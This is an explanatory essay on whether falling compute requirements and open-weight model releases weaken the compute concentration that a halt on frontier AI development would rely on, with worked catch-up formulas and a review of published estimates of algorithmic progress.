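# How Algorithmic Efficiency and Open-Weight Models Erode Compute Concentration

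## What concentrated compute is supposed to protect, and the argument that it will not last

Compute is the computing work that goes into training or running an artificial intelligence (AI) model, and also the chips that do this work. The strongest models need enormous amounts of it, and most of the chips that can supply such amounts are in a few countries, above all the United States. Plans to halt the development of more powerful AI rely on this concentration. A government with most of the chips on its own soil can stop most training by law, and because very few firms can make more of these chips, governments can also slow countries that do not join the halt. This protection may weaken, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, and some of them publish models close to the frontier (the highest capability any model has reached at a given date) for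 anyone to download.

### Training, weights and release

Nearly all current AI models are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. During training, software runs data through the network and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the network predicts the data well. These adjustments are arithmetic, so developers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, was the first model to take more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a running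 set of estimates from the research group Epoch AI.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes compute, data and algorithms as the three technical ingredients developers use to build models. A better algorithm can produce a more capable model with the same compute, or reach the same capability with less.

Once training ends, anyone who has the weights can run the model. Running it, called inference, takes a tiny fraction of the training compute for each answer. But models produce so many answers that most of the world's AI compute went to inference as of 2024, according to an estimate by Sastry and colleagues.

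A developer can keep a model's weights on its own servers and let customers send in requests. Keeping the model closed lets the developer charge for use, refuse dangerous requests and cut off abusers. Or it can publish the weights, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, and anyone can then download, run and modify the open-weight model on their own machines. Pilz and colleagues describe such a release as irreversible. Users also get the result of the training run without paying for the training.

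### Where the chips are

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster at the second threshold, running continuously, would take about twelve days to complete a run at the first. Such speeds require many chips working in parallel. Frontier projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, and these are specialized processors, unlike those in an ordinary laptop. Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 at its release in 2022. At that price, ten thousand cost $340 million and a hundred thousand cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings and electricity.

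Few companies can supply advanced AI chips. Nvidia's designs account for about two thirds of the AI computing capacity in use. TSMC, a Taiwanese firm, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, whoever designed them. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the fast memory that the chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Each of these stages is a hardware chokepoint because it has so few suppliers that a government can restrict access there.

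Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The estimate dates from October 2026 and rests largely on customs records, which are informative because nearly every advanced AI chip passes through Taiwan for packaging. A Taiwanese news report on the estimate, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), adds that the American share of newly acquired compute reached 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 18% by number of chips but only about 10% by compute because it relies on weaker chips. The concentration is therefore not eroding and, if anything, is growing, so the argument against relying on it has to be about the advantage it provides.

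Two things complicate the figure. First, hosting chips is different from training frontier models on them. Epoch AI found in 2026 that much of the world's AI compute goes to others besides the top frontier developers, so a law that bound only those developers would leave many chips available for someone else's training run. Second, a small share of a very large total can still be a lot. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data center, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which Epoch AI rates at 1.5 million H100s. Seven percent of that is about 100,000 H100s, within the range that frontier projects need.

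### What a halt gets from concentration

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Large training sites are detectable because thousands of chips in one place use a lot of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to hand over a physical object, whereas files can be copied for free. Compute is quantifiable, so a rule can specify an amount in FLOP and an inspector can check it. Finally, the supply chain is so concentrated that a few governments can decide where new chips go by controlling a few firms.

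Concentrated compute gives a halt two instruments, domestic law and chip controls. The halting jurisdiction is the country, or group of countries acting together, that stops frontier development on its territory, and an outsider is any developer beyond its legal reach. Domestic law is enough inside the jurisdiction. If the United States halted, its courts and inspectors could reach the sites that hold most of the world's AI compute, and five American companies own about 71% of that compute, by Epoch AI's count for the end of 2025. Outsiders have to be constrained by chip controls. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted the sale of advanced AI chips to China, tightening and loosening the rules several times, and with its allies it restricts the machinery for making them. The controls have a large effect on Chinese production, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as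 much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But smugglers had brought the equivalent of an estimated 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, and the middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

Planners want concentrated compute to provide a protective margin, which is the time between the start of a halt and the moment when outsiders reach the capability the halt is meant to prevent. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that if the United States paused alone, it might gain around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the paper estimates that the next closest developer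 would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

A six-month lead is small for a country with seven times its rival's compute. National totals are a poor guide to any one training run, since most chips in both countries do other work. Even so, the mismatch between the lead and the compute advantage is striking, and the erosion argument is one possible explanation.

### The erosion argument

Its premises are these:

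1. A halt protects only while outsiders cannot reach the dangerous capability with the compute they have.
2. The compute needed for a fixed capability falls fast.
3. Actors with little compute can use those savings.
4. Released weights give outsiders near-frontier capability without training.
5. Outsiders can go on from there without the leaders.

The conclusion is that the protective margin shrinks, and that it does so even if not one more chip crosses the border.

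Premise 1 is nearly a definition, but it changes what a planner has to measure. Counting chips is not enough. Protection depends on the distance between what the outsiders' chips can do and what the dangerous capability requires, and the requirement moves. A little algebra makes this plain. Suppose that on the day the halt begins, the capability takes *K* times more training compute than an outsider can muster. Suppose also that the requirement falls by a factor *r* each year, while the outsider's own compute grows by a factor *g*. Then the margin in years is

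*T* = ln *K* / (ln *r* + ln *g*).

If nothing improves (*r* and *g* both equal to 1), working chip controls would preserve the margin forever. Scher and colleagues set *r* at 3, based on the historical trend in algorithms. At that rate, an outsider who starts a hundredfold short and never gets another chip closes the gap in a little over four years. Chips also improve, and Epoch AI estimates that a dollar has bought about 49% more computation each year since 2023. An outsider with access to those better chips and a constant budget would need about three years. The hundredfold shortfall is arbitrary, and a tenfold one would halve both times. Assuming a smooth rate also makes the halt look somewhat more protective than it would be, because progress can come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute requirement about sevenfold on its own, according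 to the same draft treaty.

All of this depends on premise 3. Someone else's discovery lowers an outsider's costs only if the outsider learns of it and can apply it at a small scale. Pilz and colleagues observe that leading developers have become secretive. They cite OpenAI, which published the architecture and training details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable for GPT-4 in 2023.

Secrecy about methods does not weaken premise 4, however. An outsider can download a finished model without training it, and could do so even if algorithms never improved again. Such a model is near the frontier but usually not at it. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open-weight model six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. Cheaper training and free weights therefore support the conclusion independently. A government that banned the release of new weights would still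 face falling training costs, and it could not recall weights already downloaded.

### Matching the halted level and passing it

"The dangerous capability" in premise 1 is ambiguous. A halt may be meant to stop outsiders from matching the level at which the leaders stopped, or to stop them from building something more capable than anything that existed when the halt began.

Which of these matters depends on where the danger lies. If the leaders' last models can already help a malicious user design a pathogen or break into a power grid, each additional actor who matches them adds to the risk. Scher and colleagues worry mainly about superintelligence, an AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, which nobody has built. On their view, an outsider with a copy of today's best model has not yet done anything irreversible, and they would let people keep using current systems.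 But they insist on stopping before a dangerous system exists, because afterwards governments would have to police the running of models as well as their training. Policing use is much harder, since inference takes so little compute. Their six-month figure for an American pause is the time others would need to match the leaders. They write that it is unclear how far the present frontier is from superintelligence.

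The premises bear differently on the two aims. The evidence for premise 2 mostly concerns catch-up progress, the fall in the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. Developers who reproduce a capability know that it is attainable and roughly how others reached it, and they can often train on the stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. An outsider trying to pass the halted level has none of these advantages and depends on frontier progress, the gain in the best attainable capability that better algorithms bring at a given amount of compute. Frontier progress may well be slower than catch-up progress.

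Premise 4 is strongest against a halt meant to keep outsiders from matching the leaders. If someone has already released weights at the dangerous level, the margin for matching is zero, and no chip threshold for training will restore it. If the halt is meant to keep outsiders from passing the leaders, a downloaded model gives them only a starting point. The argument then depends entirely on premise 5, that is, on whether outsiders can improve that model or train a better one once the leaders have stopped publishing ideas, releasing new weights and offering strong models to learn from.

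Pilz and colleagues imagine three developers with constant budgets (a very large investor, a middling company and an individual) and a "Capability X" that a model gains above some level of performance. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, then the individual. The large investor never loses its lead, because the improvements that bring X within the others' reach also advance its own models. If we change the thought experiment so that the large investor stops advancing when it reaches X, the company still matches it one step later. At the next step, if efficiency is still rising, the company passes it, because the investor's continued progress was what had kept it ahead.

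The result assumes that every developer gets every efficiency gain equally and at once, a simplification that Pilz and colleagues later relax. In practice, the largest developers find many of the gains because they have the biggest teams and the most chips for experiments. If a halt stopped their research as well as their training runs, the company would lose some of the gains it depends on. It might still use methods already in circulation to reach the level where the largest developers stopped, but take far longer to get beyond it.

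## Why cheaper training spreads capability and can also keep leaders ahead

In the thought experiment by Pilz and colleagues, three developers reach Capability X one after another, yet the richest stays ahead throughout. Both results come from a small formal model that they published in 2025 at AAAI, a large AI conference. The model describes how training turns money into performance, and what happens when every developer starts getting more performance per dollar at the same time.

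### From money to performance

A developer invests *i* dollars in training compute. Hardware price-performance, written *f*ₕ, determines how many operations the money buys. Algorithmic efficiency, written *f*ₐ, determines how well a model performs after that many operations. Performance is therefore

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)).

Pilz and colleagues use "compute efficiency" to mean the whole conversion of dollars into performance. They distinguish performance from capability. Performance is a technical score, such as how accurately a language model predicts text, and it rises fairly smoothly as compute grows. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as solving programming problems. It can appear rather suddenly once the score is high enough, which is why they give Capability X a threshold.

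Chips get cheaper over time, so the same money buys more operations, and algorithms get better, so the same operations produce a higher score. This has a performance effect, in which a developer with a fixed budget can train a better model each year, and an access effect, in which reaching a fixed level of performance costs less each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

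A hypothetical example shows how the two effects work together. Suppose a large investor can spend $100 million on a training run, a company $1 million and an individual $10,000. Capability X would cost $1 billion to train today, and compute efficiency rises tenfold a year. The table gives each budget as a multiple of the cost of X in that year, so a developer can train X once its figure reaches 1.

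| Year | Cost of X | Large investor | Company | Individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 1 | $100 million | 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | $10 million | 10 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| 3 | $1 million | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | $100,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 5 | $10,000 | 10,000 | 100 | 1 |

Everyone in the table reaches Capability X within five years, but in every row the investor has a hundred times as much compute as the company. When the company reaches X in year 3, the investor is training with a hundred times what X requires, and may have found a more dangerous Capability Y that nobody else can reach. Heim and Pilz's *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities* defines the "critical period" as the time between a capability's first appearance and the point where many poorer groups can reproduce it. They want governments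 to use that time to build defenses. In the table, it lasts two years if the concern is the company having the capability, and four if the concern is the individual.

### The catch-up time

Two quantities fix the length of this period: the compute gap *G*, meaning how many times more compute the leader has than the follower, and the yearly efficiency factor *r* from the margin formula. After *t* years, a follower on a constant budget can do what would have taken *rᵗ* times its budget at the start. It reaches the leader's starting level when *rᵗ* = *G*, so

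*t* = ln(*G*) / ln(*r*).

By the margin formula, an outsider whose compute does not grow can close a 100× gap and reach the leader's present capability in two years at *r* = 10. Cheaper chips count toward *r* only if the outsider can buy them.

Because the time needed to close a compute gap grows with the logarithm of the gap, even a big lead lasts a surprisingly short time. At *r* = 10, a gap of 10,000× takes four years to close, only twice as long as a gap of 100×. The think tank CNAS (2024) estimated that export controls, if they worked perfectly, could by 2027 leave a developer with older chips paying about ten times as much for training. By the formula, a tenfold cost increase adds a delay of one year at *r* = 10 and about two years at *r* = 3. CNAS likewise concluded that denying better hardware would delay any given level of capability by only a few years.

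The follower catches up only to where the leader used to be. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes this point about present-day developers, noting that a tenfold compute gap remains tenfold if both sides benefit equally from an improvement.

### Ceilings, lock-in and unequal gains

The example assumes that everyone has equal access to efficiency gains, that budgets stay constant, and that nobody uses a model that someone else trained. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions and add some complications.

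A performance ceiling is the complication that matters most for a halt. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s and have little left to gain. A leader at such a ceiling gets almost nothing from further efficiency, while the access effect continues, so the others catch up. Diminishing returns can have a similar effect even without a hard ceiling.

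Leaders may keep their market dominance after losing their lead in performance, because early success brings customers, economies of scale and products that are hard to switch away from. Pilz and colleagues give the example of Google building its chatbot into its search engine. These winner-takes-all effects protect market share but don't stop an outsider from training a dangerous model, so planners concerned with that risk can mostly ignore them. In direct contests such as financial trading, however, a slight edge in performance can win most of the reward, so even a small lead may be worth a great deal.

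Access to improvements is unequal in practice, and secrecy about methods is only part of the reason. Some large developers also design their own chips, which they can use earlier and more cheaply than outside customers. Secret methods still spread through leaks, staff who change jobs, and independent discovery. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability. In the catch-up formula, *r* should therefore be the rate at which gains reach the follower. If that rate is 3 when the leader's is 10, the follower needs more than four years to cover a gap of 100×.

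Training budgets also grow, which widens the gap between leaders and everyone else. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Published weights narrow the gap. Some dangerous capabilities may never have needed much compute, so concentrating compute would offer little protection against them. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of what GPT-3 took, and Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

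### What follows for a halt

A leader that halts development gives up the performance effect, while the access effect continues for everyone else. This is an inference from the model, as Pilz and colleagues do not analyze this case. But they warn that during an extended pause the access effect would gradually let more actors develop dangerous models, and that the gap could narrow if leading developers put safety ahead of capability.

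If the large investor in the table stays at its year 1 level of 1 and the other columns don't change, the company catches up in year 3. In year 4 the company can train with ten times what the investor's last model required, and by year 5 the individual has caught up too. A halt in effect caps performance only for the developers who obey it.

How long this takes depends heavily on whether the follower's compute keeps growing. Epoch AI describes many Chinese and open-model companies as having about a tenth of the compute of their frontier rivals, so *G* = 10. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year, as Scher and colleagues assume. If chip controls froze the follower's compute on the day of the halt, it would match the leader after about two years. If its compute instead grew fivefold a year, as frontier training runs have, it would need about ten months. By this rough estimate, effective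 controls would delay the follower by about fifteen months. If both sides have been growing at these rates, such a follower should also be about ten months behind today. The lag usually cited for Chinese developers is somewhat shorter, at six months, which suggests that copying and other shortcuts account for part of the difference.

Those shortcuts may run out when the leader stops. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing the leader's methods. Absorption is fast while the gap is wide and slows as it narrows, so a halted leader stays ahead for longer than its lead in months would suggest. Gan starts with a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which a follower six months behind would need twelve months to catch a leader who stopped. The model fits these figures only if 81% of the follower's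 initial progress comes from absorbing the leader's methods. Because the twelve months are an input, the model can explain such a delay but does not confirm it.

Gan also finds that if the leader halted, a follower six months behind but with equal compute would catch up in 4.4 months, so the delay depends on the follower having less compute as well as being behind in research. A leader that kept even 0.9% of its compute on capability research, compared with 50% at full speed, would never lose its place, although its lead would shrink. On these numbers, a drastic slowdown is far safer for the leader than a complete stop. But Gan calls the calibration illustrative, and the 0.9% threshold would be higher if the follower's own research were stronger.

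### Whether cheap models converge on the best ones

Pilz and colleagues leave open how much a leader's extra compute is worth. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that it is worth less and less, so "meek" models trained on small budgets will end up performing close to the best models.

Their argument rests on a scaling law, a formula fitted to many training runs that relates a model's compute to its loss. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. They use

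*L*(*C*) = 1070 · *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7,

where *C* is training compute in FLOP. No amount of compute removes the 1.7. The rest shrinks slowly, and halving it takes roughly 90 times as much compute.

Gundlach and colleagues then compare a meek developer, who spends $1,000 on training every year, with a leading one who starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by about 3.6 each year. For both, hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms improve 2.8-fold. The gap in loss starts at zero, grows, and then shrinks. With their default values, it peaks at around 0.20 after about 3.3 years, when the leader uses 70 times as much compute. By year ten the gap has fallen to about 0.09, although the leader uses some 340,000 times as much compute.

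This is consistent with leaders pulling away. Over the same ten years, the meek developer falls further behind in time, and its year-ten model only matches what the leader had soon after year five. The leader's advantage grows in both compute and time. It shrinks only in loss, because both developers are approaching the same minimum loss. Whether a leader's advantage erodes therefore depends on how good a proxy loss is for what people care about or fear.

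Gundlach and colleagues offer several reasons to think the gap between leading models and cheaper ones widens and then narrows. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam for language models, follow an S-shaped curve in loss, and the gap in scores also opens and then closes. They also found that the best commercial models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) were closing on the best models at any price. They admit that the evidence is thin. When they grouped models by number of parameters, the gap looked constant or even growing. Using an older scaling law also moves the gap's peak from three years to about ten.

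The floor is the weakest point. It exists because the model learns to predict a fixed body of human text, and there is only so much to learn from it. Developers now also train models by trial and error on tasks and on data that other models generate, and Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether their result holds for these methods. They are also unsure about adversarial settings, where a competitor with more compute can search for situations its opponent handles badly.

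*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by largely the same group, narrows the claim considerably. It proves that the gap must eventually close on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. On a measure with no upper limit, the gap closes only if performance grows extremely slowly with compute (more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm), and most natural measures of this kind grow faster than that. For example, a cheaper model can catch up with the leader in its chance of completing a one-hour programming task, which cannot exceed 100%, while the leader keeps its advantage in the length of the longest task it can manage half the time, which has no limit.

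Chess shows how capability can spread while leaders stay ahead. The strongest engines can keep improving against each other, but any cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so the differences between engines have long been irrelevant to someone who only wants to beat a human. Many dangers likewise require only a fixed level of capability. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through making a pathogen, further improvement adds little to the harm. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that many small developers may eventually reach such a level, in which case controls on compute can only delay the spread. Dangers that depend on outmatching an opponent, such as adapting to a defender who is also improving, may remain limited to whoever has the most compute. The same may be true of superintelligence if capability has no ceiling near the human level, and a halt would then take away an advantage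 the leader would otherwise have kept.

### Whether cheaper training reduces spending

Convergence is harder to believe because developers have not begun to spend less. When the Chinese company DeepSeek matched a leading open model in early 2025 with about a tenth of the usual training compute, many commentators predicted that demand for AI chips would fall. Epoch AI argued in a newsletter that algorithmic progress instead raises total spending on compute.

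It gives two mechanisms. The first is the performance effect again. If each operation yields more, a very large training run should produce a better model than before, which makes it more worth paying for. DeepSeek's main innovations should also work at the largest scales, so they give the richest developers a reason to spend more. The second mechanism is substitution. When AI services get cheaper, firms use them in place of other things, especially human labor. If firms switch readily enough, their total spending on AI rises even though each unit costs less. Economists call this readiness the elasticity of substitution, and when it exceeds one, spending on AI grows as a share of the economy.

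Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, made a similar case by citing the Jevons paradox, the idea that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption. The newsletter argues that the paradox alone does not settle the question for AI. More efficient water use has often led to more water use, but better fuel economy in cars mostly saves money, so the answer has to come from data on AI itself. Spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold during a period of rapid algorithmic progress, so efficiency does not always cut spending. But the rise does not show that efficiency caused the increase, because investors were also responding to the discovery that larger models work better.

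The newsletter notes that the cost of a computation fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Spending on computers rose to about 1% of American GDP by 2000, then declined as a share of GDP once the market was saturated. AI could follow the same course if its uses stop at chatbots that most people already have. The newsletter predicts that they will not stop there, because AI that can do most remote work would open up a far larger market.

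So far the bet looks good. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter of 2026. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, close to the rate Gundlach and colleagues assumed for their leading developer. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), demand for AI output also seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. The leaders appear to need the spending to stay ahead. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* puts the growth in frontier compute at nearly 5,000×, compared with 7.5× from algorithmic improvements that all developers shared. This pace cannot continue indefinitely, though. Worldwide investment in AI infrastructure is approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI notes that even faster growth would require dramatic economic changes.

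Gundlach et al. and Epoch AI agree that any fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. They disagree about whether new, valuable tasks will keep appearing where extra compute gives an advantage. High spending is weak evidence that such tasks will keep appearing, since a developer might rationally pay a lot for an advantage that lasts only a few years.

The rebound matters for a halt mainly because outsiders would also spend more. Efficiency gains would make large training runs more attractive to them too, and customers and investors whom the halted leaders could no longer serve would have money to place elsewhere. If the company in the table increased its spending tenfold each year while efficiency also improved tenfold, it would close its hundredfold gap in one year instead of two, provided it could buy the chips.

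## How fast the compute needed for a given capability falls

How long concentrated compute can protect a halt depends heavily on *r*, the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed capability falls each year. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues puts *r* at 3. Other estimates include 6, 10 and 60, and Scher himself has put the likely rate at 20, within a range from 2 to 200. An outsider that starts with a hundredth of the compute it needs and never adds more would wait more than six years if *r* is 2, and about ten months if *r* is 200. No central estimate is below 2, so the weak form of premise 2, that the requirement falls, is safe. How fast it falls depends on which models one compares and what one counts as compute.

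### Catch-up progress and frontier progress

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" for two different rates, and for both they usually count better training data along with better algorithms.

Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach an existing capability. Measuring it requires each model's release date, score and estimated training compute.

Frontier progress, the gain in capability at a given amount of compute, is harder to measure. Measuring it directly would require training a model with today's compute and the methods of, for example, 2020, which nobody has done. Instead, researchers usually train small models of several sizes with the old methods and extrapolate.

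A simple equation connects the two rates:

*C* = *k* · ln *F* + *b*.

Here *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute adds, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Suppose *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year. A developer who holds compute fixed gains Δ*b* in capability, which is frontier progress. A developer who only wants to match last year's capability needs exp(Δ*b*/*k*) times less compute, which is catch-up progress. In theory, either rate can be calculated from the other if *k* is known.

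The conversion works only if better methods raise capability by the same amount at every scale, and often they don't. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives distillation as an example. If the largest run so far took 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce its result with less compute, but spending 10²⁵ FLOP on distillation does not produce a more capable model. Some other improvements help mostly in large runs, so a small developer may not get the savings measured there. And the first model to reach a level may have used far more compute than it needed, which makes the second model look like a breakthrough.

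A fast catch-up rate is therefore good evidence that outsiders can match a leader that has stopped, but only weak evidence that they can pass it. Nearly all the estimates below are catch-up rates or combine catch-up with other kinds of progress.

### The threefold estimate

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the standard figure. It found that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) restates this as 2.83× a year, or a total gain of 22,000×.

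The estimate uses data up to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers have since put much more into post-training, which includes teaching models to reason at length before they answer. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models brought roughly a tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests, which the pre-training rate does not include.

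The 3× estimate was also never very precise. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5× to 64×. Ho concedes a deeper problem in one of his own papers, where he assumed that every lab has equally good methods at any given date. That is false, and Parker Whitfill, another researcher, has argued that it could bias the estimate badly in either direction, possibly making it nine times too high.

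*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay from February 2026, lists three similar halving times, but their agreement gives the figure less support than it seems to, because they measure different things. The first, eight months, is the pre-training estimate. The second, six months, is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the third, seven and a half months, comes from the falling price of running open models. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) provides a closer check by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and arrives at about 3.5× a year.

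Official documents still rely on the older work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a rate of 2× to 6× a year, citing a 2024 study.

### One scale for all the benchmarks

A benchmark, a standard test for AI models, is useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%, which makes long trends hard to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, much as examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Because many models were tested on several benchmarks, 1,324 scores are enough to estimate all the capabilities and difficulties. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, GPT-4.5 of 2.09 and GPT-5 of 2.65. The capability of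 the best models has risen by about 0.55 a year.

To turn capability into compute, they estimated *k* from model families, which are models that one company trained by the same recipe at different sizes, so that differences in capability should come from compute alone. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1), with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168, and *b* rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. Since exp(0.297/0.168) is about 6, the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

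The conversion is based entirely on twelve models in three Llama families. The first family implies 5× a year, Llama 2 implies 4×, and Llama 3.1 implies 20×. Extra compute raised capability less in the Llama 3.1 family, so the calculation attributes more of the progress to better methods. Ho and colleagues don't know why this family differs. They trust it least but found no strong reason to drop it, and their full range is 1× to 50×.

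Other reasonable choices move the answer as well:

- Following the most efficient models at each date, instead of the most capable, gives 9×.
- Estimating *k* from every model with a known compute figure gives about 3×. This is probably too low, because newer models have both more compute and better methods, and the fit credits compute with some of what the methods did.
- A plain regression on compute and release date gives 20×.

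In an appendix, Ho and colleagues measure the decline more directly. They sorted models into narrow bands of capability, identified the first model in each band and every later one that used less compute than any before it, and measured how fast the minimum fell. Ten bands had enough data, and the yearly reductions were 5×, 3×, 400×, 300×, 10×, 40×, 20×, 10×, 2× and 2×, in order of rising capability. The median is 10×. The bands overlap, and the two with reductions of 400× and 300× share two thirds of their width, so both values may well reflect the same few models. Ho and colleagues call this method quite unreliable and use it only as a check.

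The same paper also gives an approximate measure of frontier progress. Better methods raised capability by about 0.3 units a year at fixed compute, somewhat more than half of the total annual rise of 0.55. A direct comparison of models with similar compute gives a median of 0.4, but individual results range from 0.1 to 1.6. The step from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 was 0.56 units. If the estimate of 0.3 units a year is right, an outsider whose compute equaled the leaders' but never grew would have needed almost two years of general progress in methods to match that step. The calculation assumes that *k* never changes, which Ho and colleagues lacked the data to test.

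### The cheapest model at each level

In December 2025 Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the appendix method his main one in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He thought it odd to distrust the direct method for lack of data while relying on twelve Llama models.

He used models from 2023 to 2025, with compute estimates that Epoch AI rates "confident" or "likely" and capability scores from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index then averaged ten benchmarks. For each threshold on the index (5 points, 10, 15 and so on), he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The slope of the line is the yearly rate at which the compute needed to reach that threshold fell.

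The compute requirement fell 8.6× a year at 20 points, 210× at 25, 17× at 30 and about 30,000× at 45. The median across levels is 16×, a halving every 2.9 months. A weighted average of the slopes gives 57×, which Scher rounds to 60×, a halving every two months. He chose the weights himself and gave none to levels of 50 points and above, where at most two models defined the line and the requirement fell more slowly, by 2× to 11× a year.

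The average is much less robust than the median. Removing only the 45-point level and keeping Scher's other weights lowers it from 57× to about 25×. After weighing his results against the earlier literature, Scher put the likely rate lower, at 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

He also kept distilled models in his data, while Ho and colleagues removed them from their main analysis. Keeping them seems right for measuring catch-up progress, because an outsider trying to match a capability will distill from existing models where it can. Leaving out the compute this saves would understate how fast the outsider can catch up.

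### Outliers and wasteful models

Much of the criticism came from Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who co-wrote *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, in the comments under Scher's post. He first objected to the choice of starting points. xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B were reputed to make up for mediocre methods with enormous compute. If such a model is the first to reach a level of capability, the measured compute needed for that level falls sharply when an efficient model reaches it next.

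Scher reran the analysis without the two models. The weighted average fell from 57× to 44×, and the median stayed at 16×. Shah accepted that his claim had been wrong as stated, but added that this was a large change to come from effectively one data point, Grok 3. That model is a clear example of the problem in Scher's data. It was the first to score above 45 points, and about a week later Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the compute, although training methods had not improved tenfold in that week.

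Epoch AI's table of models includes two with similar capability scores but very different training compute. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but labels the figure speculative. It estimates that Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10²⁴. The second estimate has a firmer basis, since *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's paper on the model, describes how the company trained the model's predecessor further on about 15 trillion tokens. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a continuously updated version of the Rosetta Stone scale with different units, Grok 4 scores 147.4 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2.

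The estimated rate of decline depends heavily on the starting model. Measured from Grok 4, the compute needed for this level fell 86-fold in under seven months, a rate of more than 3,000× a year. But sixteen days after Grok 4, Alibaba released a version of Qwen3-235B that took 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 145.8, well within the error margins of Grok 4's score. Measured from that model, the next step is DeepSeek-V3.2 in December 2025, which took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and scores 146.5, giving a rate of about 1.5× a year. The two rates differ by a factor of two thousand, though both come from models in the same table.

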